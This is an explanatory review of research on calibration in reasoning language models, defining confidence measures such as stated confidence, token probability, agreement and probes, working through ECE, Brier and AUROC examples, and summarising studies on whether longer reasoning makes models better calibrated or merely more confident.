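# When longer deliberation makes language models more certain than they should be

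## What does it mean for a model to be more certain than it should be?

A language model is overconfident when its confidence in a set of answers exceeds the share of those answers that are right. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and people often trust an answer more when the reasoning is long and ends confidently. Researchers disagree about whether the extra reasoning makes a model's confidence more accurate or only higher.

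In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, which city became the UK's first European City of Culture in 1990. The answer is Glasgow. After several hundred tokens of reasoning, the model answered York. It added that it was not 100% sure and put its confidence at 85% "because I've heard this before". A small classifier that read the model's internal activity just before the answer gave York a 66.5% chance of being right.

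Detecting overconfidence takes many answers. One wrong answer given at 85% confidence is weak evidence of it, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on 15 of every 100 such answers. On 1,000 questions from the same trivia dataset, with ten responses to each, Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average, mostly because the confidence was too high.

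### Tokens, chains of thought and thinking budgets

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then picks one of these tokens, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text before the next step.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning trace is the record of it that a reader sees. The chain of thought can change the answer because the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on all the text before them, including what the model itself wrote. Users of earlier models got a chain of thought by asking for one ("think step by step"). Developers train reasoning models to write a long one by default, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards correct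 final answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early reasoning models.

Length is only part of the difference. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) point to how these chains explore alternatives, check answers and backtrack, and they show that confidence changes as the chain goes on. They interrupted one chain of thought at every token and made the model answer immediately. It correctly named Cleisthenes each time, but its confidence rose when the chain verified the answer, fell when the chain mentioned Pericles, and rose again once the chain had ruled him out.

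A thinking budget controls how many tokens of reasoning a model may write. Some developers offer named levels of effort and others a token count. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matched the two by estimating how many tokens corresponded to the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, then giving Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet budgets of those sizes. Actual use varies widely between models. On the interactive spatial puzzles in *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 319 thinking tokens per attempt at medium effort and solved 74.1% of the tasks. Kimi K3, which has no medium setting and ran at high, averaged 24,015 tokens and solved 32.0%. A longer trace therefore doesn't indicate better reasoning when comparing different models.

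Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question. Besides having the model reason for longer, developers can use it to sample several chains of thought for the same question and take the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency.

### Four quantities that all go by the name of confidence

*Stated confidence*, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is the probability or phrase with which a model describes how sure it is. Anyone who can read the output can observe it. For the leading closed models, it is often the only available measure of confidence besides repeated sampling because, as Mei and colleagues note, their developers generally withhold token probabilities. Because it is generated text, it is also sensitive to how one asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*,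 Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and got 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. They then offered the same models a bet on the same questions, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and nothing for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated at least 90.

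*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the token expressing its answer, given all the text before it. When an answer has several tokens, researchers average or otherwise combine their probabilities. They need either the model's weights or a provider that reports these values. After a chain of thought, token probability measures how well the answer follows from the text just written, not how likely the answer is to be true. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that leaving a single earlier round of reasoning and answering in the model's context pushes this probability close to one without improving accuracy.

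The *agreement rate* is the share of independently sampled responses that give the same answer. Measuring it requires no special access to the model, but ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one. It detects instability but misses any mistake that the model makes every time. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example using a similar measure, based on resampling from partway through a trace. The question was where a character in a story would look for a logbook. QwQ-32B reasoned in three steps from the logbook's latest physical location, answered wrongly, and scored 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B deliberated at much greater length, answered correctly, and scored 0.535.

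A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, here to predict whether its answer is right. The one that Xi and colleagues used is a logistic regression,

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations at the last token before the answer, $w$ and $b$ are weights fitted on about 10,000 graded responses, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Only someone who runs the model can compute it, and only after collecting answers of known correctness to train on. When the reading happens matters too. According to *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes that read the activity after the model has written its solution have lower calibration error, in most layers of the network, than probes that read it beforehand.

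These quantities have different causes, so they can differ on a single question. The York answer had a stated confidence of 85% and a probe reading of 66.5%. Its token probability could have been 0.99 if its trace had ended in a sentence that all but named York, and its agreement rate would have been 0.6 if six of ten fresh chains of thought had ended in York. These last two figures are invented, but the definitions allow them. The measures can also be nearly unrelated across whole datasets. In the Qwen2.5 models, raw stated confidence and probe readings had a rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 would mean identical ordering and 0 no relationship. Probe readings correlated moderately with sampling agreement, but Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probes to predict agreement rather than correctness, so some correlation was to be expected. The models are also small and come from a single family.

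Agreement among measures of confidence also does not show that the confidence is justified. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders and selected the cases where it chose the same wrong option every time. In those cases, every measure of confidence they tried stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89, with the probe at 0.67.

### Calibration and its measures

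Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p,$$

so that of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The definition applies to any of the four quantities above, as long as it lies on a scale from 0 to 1.

For $n$ answers, let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

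$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i.$$

A negative value means underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) looks at separate ranges of confidence. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin $b$, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|.$$

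The Brier score is the mean squared error of the individual confidences, lower being better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the level of confidence and looks only at the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

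$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A value of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

A model might give ten answers, six with 0.9 confidence and four with 0.6 confidence, and get three right in each group.

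- **Gap.** Mean confidence is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6)/10 = 0.78 and accuracy is 6/10, so the gap is 0.18.
- **ECE.** The bin at 0.9 has accuracy 0.5 and contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The bin at 0.6 has accuracy 0.75 and contributes 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The total is 0.30.
- **Brier score.** At 0.9, each right answer costs 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The sum is 0.03 + 2.43 + 0.48 + 0.36 = 3.30, or 0.33 per answer.
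- **AUROC.** Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3 of them, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer is ahead in 9. That gives (3 + 6)/24 = 0.375.

ECE came out larger than the gap because the model was overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. The gap lets the two errors cancel (0.24 − 0.06), while ECE adds them up. It can never be the other way round. Since the bins together contain every answer,

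$$\text{gap} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b),$$

$$|\text{gap}| \le \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b| = \text{ECE},$$

where the second line is the triangle inequality. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. Both must cover the same answers, and in practice that is easy to get wrong: Qwen3-14B produced a readable confidence score for only 72% of its responses on one of the datasets that Xi and colleagues used, so an accuracy figure for all the responses does not belong beside an ECE for the scored ones.

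In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and forecast its chances on each. On the 87 valid problems, the forecasts added up to 53.67 successes, but the model solved nine. Every bin was overconfident, so the gap and the ECE are equal, at 0.513. The Brier score, 0.351, is worse than that of a constant forecast of 0.5. The forecasts were still of some use for deciding what to try first. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more, compared with five of the other 70. Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the size of the gap. The model made its forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure confidence in a finished answer.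 Picking problems with high forecasts also tends to pick the ones where the forecast was too high.

### Why one number is not enough

A model that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the ten-answer example, stating 0.6 for every answer would lower ECE from 0.30 to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, but AUROC would be 0.5. Something similar happened with the Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions where all the signals were available. Recalibrated stated confidence had about half the ECE of sampling agreement (0.033 against 0.068) because it clustered near the average accuracy, but its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147).

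The Brier score registers both faults, as one can see by splitting it into three parts. If all the answers in a bin share the same confidence,

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the weighted squared difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, resolution is the weighted squared distance of each bin's accuracy from overall accuracy, and uncertainty is accuracy times one minus accuracy. In the worked example, the Brier score is 0.105 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.33. Because the score combines these terms, models that differ in accuracy and calibration can receive the same score. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the best Brier score, 0.103, although Gemini was more accurate (82.7% against 76.0%) but less well calibrated (ECE of 0.086 against 0.069).

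ECE also depends on the number of bins and the sample size, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between papers mean little. For the same probe on the same 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen. Small samples inflate ECE. The probe on Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.015 over 10,000 responses, but between 0.028 and 0.053 in random subsets of 500.

With those cautions, here are three kinds of confidence for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, measured by Xi and colleagues after the model had reasoned:

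| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.82 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.95 |

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on other questions from the same dataset. But it was also well calibrated on three further sets of factual questions, where its ECE stayed below 0.08 while that of stated confidence ranged from 0.44 to 0.66. On a set of mathematics problems, it still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. Most of its AUROC of 0.95 comes from separating questions the model can answer from questions it can't. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.65, and choosing the answer it scored highest did about as well as a majority vote.

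### When higher confidence is an error

The change in the gap equals the change in mean confidence minus the change in accuracy. If longer reasoning raises a model's mean confidence from 0.78 to 0.90 and its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75, the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.15, and the model is better calibrated on average. If accuracy stays at 0.60, the gap grows to 0.30. For a model that began underconfident, a rise in confidence with no rise in accuracy may improve calibration.

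A model's stated confidence shows overconfidence only when compared with its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports results from an image quiz of 102 chart-reading items. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated nearly the same average confidence, 97.9 and 97.8 out of 100, but GPT-5.6-sol was right on 97.1% of the items and Gemini-3.1-Pro on 84.3%. Claude Fable 5 was also right on 97.1% but stated an average of only 89.3, which makes it underconfident by almost eight points. Older models were far more overconfident in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025), which asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo to judge whether arguments were logically valid. Both stated 100 for every answer but were right only 62% and 66% of the time, respectively. Identical scores cannot rank right answers above wrong ones, so the AUROC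 is exactly 0.5 for both models.

To detect overconfidence, one has to count both the right and wrong answers a model gives at the same confidence level. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong, which is a real hazard for anyone relying on the answer. But this finding alone doesn't show overconfidence, because accuracy among wrong answers is always zero, so any confidence looks excessive. Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some confident errors.

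Longer reasoning often raises accuracy, so a model's gain in confidence has to be compared with its gain in accuracy. When Ding and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting, the share of spatial puzzles Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved rose from 29.6% to 74.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved between 29.6% and 33.6% at every setting. If both models had started out well calibrated and become 40 points more confident, Sonnet would have ended slightly underconfident, while nearly all of Flash's added confidence would have been unjustified.

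## Are reasoning models better calibrated than models that answer at once?

Reasoning models usually state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary models, but how much better depends on the questions and on how researchers ask for the confidence. In the broadest comparison, Yoon and colleagues tested six open reasoning models against instruction-tuned models (ordinary chat models trained to follow requests) from the same four families. All have about 32 billion parameters. Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ) share one counterpart, Qwen2.5-Instruct, while GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep each have a separate one. Qwen3 is its own counterpart because users can switch its thinking mode on or off.

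Every model, including the non-reasoning counterparts, received the same instructions to reason step by step, assess its confidence in its answer, then pick one of ten labelled levels, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The counterparts therefore did not answer at once, and the comparison is between a long chain of thought that explores and backtracks and a shorter, more direct one.

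Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two contain factual questions (TriviaQA and NonambigQA), and four contain multiple-choice problems from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 pairings, counting those in which both the Brier score and AUROC improved. The Brier score improved in all 36 pairings and ECE in 34, and all three measures improved in 32.

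The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning barely helps a model recall a fact. If calibration improves on these questions, higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 |
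| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 |

GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, was seven points less accurate on NonambigQA than GLM-4, which answers at once. But GLM-Z1 had a lower expected calibration error, and its confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.721 compared with 0.643 for GLM-4. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct, which also answers at once, put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely across the levels, though both models rarely reported confidence below 55%.

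In the May 2025 version of the paper, the tables give QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking identical results on all six datasets, 24 figures in all, to three decimals. Two different models would hardly match that closely, so one set of figures is presumably a copy of the other. The overall result doesn't depend on them, since the count without both models is 21 of 24. Yoon and colleagues kept the full count of 33 out of 36 in the abstract of the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The Qwen3 pair is especially valuable because it changes the mode of reasoning but not the model's weights. A separate run, in which models chose a verbal label without seeing the numbers, does have distinct figures for Qwen3. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.079 with thinking on and 0.169 with it off, at accuracies of 0.742 and 0.717.

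The ordinary model had the higher AUROC in three pairings, all on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues traced this to a cue in the format. Ordinary models tended to choose 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they picked the closest one. A missing answer is a real sign of error, but open questions have no list of options to check against.

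### The way of asking matters too

Yoon and colleagues also asked the models for a probability such as 0.95 instead of one of the ten levels. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, which is worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct's ECE with the levels. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model no longer had the lower ECE in three of the four pairs tested (0.380 against 0.374 for the Qwen2.5 pair, 0.306 against 0.217 for GLM, and 0.380 against 0.379 for Qwen3). The reasoning model still had the higher AUROC in every pair on both datasets.

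The main experiments always took the most probable next token, but developers often recommend some randomness for reasoning models. When R1-Distill-Qwen ran with its recommended setting, it lost its advantage in ranking. Its AUROC was 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, slightly below Qwen2.5-Instruct on both, though its ECE was still much lower. Reasoning models did better under most conditions, but neither their advantage in level of confidence nor their advantage in ranking held under every procedure tested.

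### Confidence improves along the chain

A comparison between two models can't show that the chain of thought itself is responsible for a difference in calibration, since the models also differ in training. Yoon and colleagues therefore cut off each chain at every tenth of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model immediately give an answer and a confidence level. Because the model answered even at 0%, each confidence level refers to a particular answer. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes this from confidence stated before any answer exists, which estimates whether the model will be able to solve the problem.

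For this test, they used only the two factual datasets, where accuracy changes little when the reasoning stops early. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also cut reasoning short on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy on those datasets rises as more of the reasoning is kept, so a better match between confidence and accuracy could reflect more correct answers.

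In the reasoning models, calibration improved steadily as the chain of thought went on. A straight line fitted to each measure showed a significant improvement in every case except Qwen3's ECE. The ordinary models mostly showed no significant trend, and where they did, calibration got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier score was best before they had written any reasoning, so the chain of thought did not improve their calibration on these questions and may have harmed it.

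### Which part of the reasoning helps

To find out which parts of the chain make the difference, Yoon and colleagues edited the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model answer from the edited text. In one version, they dropped the final passage where the model assesses its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed every alternative and every change of direction, leaving only what supported the final answer.

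| Chain of thought | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

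Removing the explicit assessment of confidence changed little. Removing alternatives and backtracking nearly quadrupled expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA, from 0.042 to 0.161, although the model was right just as often.

These figures also give an estimate of the model's mean confidence, which can exceed its accuracy by at most the ECE, and exceeds it by exactly the ECE if the model is overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, R1-Distill-Qwen's mean confidence on TriviaQA was about 0.85 with no chain of thought, 0.77 with the original chain, and 0.89 with the one-sided chain. On NonambigQA it was about 0.82, 0.69 and 0.84. By these estimates, the model's own reasoning lowered its confidence, while the same reasoning with the doubts and rival answers removed raised it above the level with no chain of thought.

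The ablation probably overstates the role of alternatives. GPT-4.1 pruned them from chains that already lacked the confidence assessment, so the fair baseline ECE for TriviaQA is 0.063. The pruning also removed much of the hedging, as one published example shows. Asked which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order, the model first considered Denmark, then Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and said more than once that it wasn't certain. The pruned chain is three short paragraphs that mention only Denmark and express no doubt. Some of the rise in ECE must therefore come from the missing hedges, since removing hedges alone raised it to 0.109. Against the fair baseline, pruning also left AUROC on NonambigQA slightly higher (0.728 against 0.718), so ranking got worse only on TriviaQA.

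Without the hedges, the model became more overconfident but better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct. On TriviaQA it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the use of only two levels, but that can't be the full explanation, because merging the levels of a well-ordered scale creates ties and lowers AUROC. It seems more likely that the hedges were a poor guide to correctness but still influenced the model's confidence.

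Models not trained to reason can also become better calibrated when they imitate reasoning. Yoon and colleagues gave three such models worked examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning before each question. Expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5, and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4, while accuracy changed by no more than two points. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the style of reasoning rather than from anything specific to reasoning models. The experiment supports this, but the baseline had no worked examples, so the models may also have copied a more cautious way of reporting confidence from the examples.

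When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of a finished chain of thought and let the model continue, calibration did not necessarily improve further. They take this to mean that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the amount. The next section discusses experiments that vary the thinking budget directly.

### Harder questions and different training

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) separated two ways of training a reasoning model: reinforcement learning and distillation, which fine-tunes a model on long chains of thought written by a stronger one. They compared three 32-billion-parameter models, asking each for its confidence as a percentage. The models were Qwen2.5-Instruct; R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1; and Skywork-OR1, which is R1-Distill-Qwen after further reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues also tested these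 three models; Skywork-OR1 is the fuller name of OR1-Preview.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Instruct: accuracy, ECE | R1-Distill-Qwen: accuracy, ECE | Skywork-OR1: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.7%, 0.752 | 65.7%, 0.240 | 51.3%, 0.183 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.4%, 0.411 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 63.6%, 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA | 31.2%, 0.446 | 48.1%, 0.352 | 50.4%, 0.298 |
| LiveBench reasoning puzzles | 42.7%, 0.472 | 73.3%, 0.152 | 84.7%, 0.074 |
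| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.3%, 0.623 | 7.3%, 0.702 | 6.8%, 0.624 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 35.2%, 0.438 | 36.3%, 0.483 | 36.2%, 0.442 |

On the first four tests, calibration improved with distillation and improved further with reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement from distillation came from higher accuracy. The sum of accuracy and ECE, again an estimate of mean confidence, ranges from 0.76 to 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and from 0.83 to 0.90 for R1-Distill-Qwen. The distilled model was about as confident as Qwen2.5-Instruct, or slightly more so, but it was right far more often. Its confidence was also more informative, with AUROC on GPQA Diamond rising from 0.603 to 0.798.

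Zeng and colleagues noted an apparent drawback of distillation. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which measures how well low confidence picks out wrong answers, often fell. But this measure also depends on how common errors are. On AIME, it fell from 0.959 to 0.753, while the value expected from random confidence scores, which equals the share of wrong answers, fell from 0.90 to 0.34. Relative to chance, low confidence was therefore a better warning of errors on AIME after distillation than before.

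On the factual tests, distillation made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning only brought it back to about the level of Qwen2.5-Instruct. This seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues, who found the distilled model much better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct on factual questions. The way the models were asked for their confidence probably explains some of the difference, since the distilled model's advantage on NonambigQA also disappeared when Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number. The difficulty of the questions may also explain some of it. R1-Distill-Qwen answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of SimpleQA questions, and a model that seldom states confidence below 55% cannot be calibrated on SimpleQA.

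Zeng and colleagues also found that no single way of asking for confidence was best for every model and test. When they asked in a second turn, after the model had answered, Qwen2.5-Instruct's ECE on AIME dropped from 0.752 to 0.289, not far above R1-Distill-Qwen's 0.193 with the same method. On SimpleQA, however, the second turn raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.324 to 0.551.

### Declining to answer

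SimpleQA and FreshQA distinguish three outcomes: correct, incorrect and not attempted. An ECE calculated only on the attempted questions doesn't measure how well a model judges when to decline. Across the two tests, these reasoning models declined far less often than the instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-Instruct at 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the reasoning models R1-Distill-Qwen and Skywork-OR1 left 76 and 63. Among DeepSeek's much larger models, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 left 81.

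The extra attempts were nearly all wrong. On the questions that only the 32B reasoning models tried to answer, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 3.7% of the time and Skywork-OR1 was right 3.2% of the time. R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.717 on these questions, so its mean confidence was around 75%. A user of the ordinary model would have got an admission of ignorance instead of a confident answer that was almost always wrong.

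Comparing models that attempted different questions can be misleading, so Zeng and colleagues also compared models of the same size on the questions they had all attempted. At 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen were almost equally accurate (17.4% and 17.5%), so the rise in ECE from 0.591 for the first to 0.640 for the second reflects higher confidence. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 (34.6% against 27.5%) and had a lower ECE (0.317 against 0.496). By the same estimate as before, its mean confidence was also lower (0.66 against 0.77).

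Reasoning does not always make models less willing to decline to answer. Zeng and colleagues note that in earlier tests, OpenAI's o1 was both better calibrated than GPT-4o and more likely to leave a question unanswered. The distilled models in their main comparison were trained from base models, without the general instruction training that the ordinary models received. That missing training may explain some of the distilled models' reluctance to decline, as discussed in the section on training rewards.

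Zeng and colleagues also compared reasoning chains of different lengths on the science questions. Accuracy and stated confidence were both lower for longer chains, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. ECE was stable up to about 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that in the smaller models. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so this pattern doesn't show what would happen if a model reasoned longer about the same question.

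### How well calibrated are the strongest models?

The models in both comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Among the larger models of that period, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had markedly lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, according to Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*

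Tests that newer models have nearly mastered leave little room for overconfidence, so the models can look very well calibrated on them. If a model answers a fraction $a$ of the questions correctly, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most $1 - a$. In Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, that limit was 2.9 percentage points for GPT-5.6-sol and 15.7 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose actual gap was 13.5.

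Calibration errors can still be very large on problems that a model mostly fails to solve, as with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's advance forecasts for open conjectures.

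## What happens to confidence when the same model is made to think longer?

In most of the models studied, long chains of thought end in wrong answers more often than short ones. Hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers, so this pattern doesn't show that thinking longer makes a model less reliable. Researchers have to vary the amount of thinking on the same questions to find out what longer thinking does.

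The two comparisons can point in opposite directions. Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% of them right, and spends 8,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 40% right. Doubling its thinking budget leaves the easy questions at 90% and raises the hard ones to 50%. Within either run, the long traces are much less accurate than the short ones, yet the extra thinking only helped. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an intervention,

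$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{length} = \ell) \neq P(\text{right} \mid do(\text{length} = \ell)).$$

### Long traces as a warning sign

Trace length can be a useful warning of errors even if it doesn't cause them. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested whether length alone could rank a model's answers, treating shorter traces as more confident. They tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 on ten datasets. On average, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.03 of that of stated confidence. The two measures overlap only partly, and adding them together on a common scale gave the best ranking in 110 of 120 comparisons among the larger models. Length also works when nobody has asked the model how sure it is. But because length is a token count, it can rank answers without giving the probability that any of them is right.

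Long solutions are a stronger sign of error in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its best groups, which were of moderate length, and 44.4% in the longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell less, by about 27 points, and Qwen3's hardly changed with length. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), longer traces came with slightly better results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 out of 1 in the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 in the longest, although scores varied widely within each quarter.

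Difficulty accounts for some of the relationship between length and error. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), five reasoning models produced longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, though the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Devic and colleagues found that length still predicted errors after they adjusted for difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty more directly by comparing solutions to the same problem. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of 150 problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong solutions, the wrong ones averaged 5,541 tokens longer for one model and 5,910 for the other.

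Even this comparison doesn't show that length does harm. The error may cause the length, because a model that makes a mistake may keep reasoning when its results don't fit. Devic and colleagues give some support for this explanation. They attribute the signal to words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible continuations. Long traces contain more of these words, and counting them also ranks answers well.

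Devic and colleagues attribute the link between length and correctness to reasoning training, since length was a weak indicator of correctness in the ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with thinking on and off and found length equally informative in both modes on open-ended mathematics. The strongest result came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi did reproduce the earlier figures on multiple-choice questions, and concludes that answer format explains the difference.

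Because length predicts errors, another measure of confidence may seem to predict them when it only tracks length. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in a measure that estimates uncertainty from a model's internal activity. The measure outperformed established methods both in the usual comparison and in one that controlled for length.

### Changing the length on purpose

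Researchers make models think longer by raising the effort setting, allowing more thinking tokens, asking for more thorough reasoning in the prompt, or using budget forcing, which appends "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Developers train models to work at their effort settings, whereas budget forcing makes a model continue past the point where it would have stopped. A small token budget can cut the model off before it has finished.

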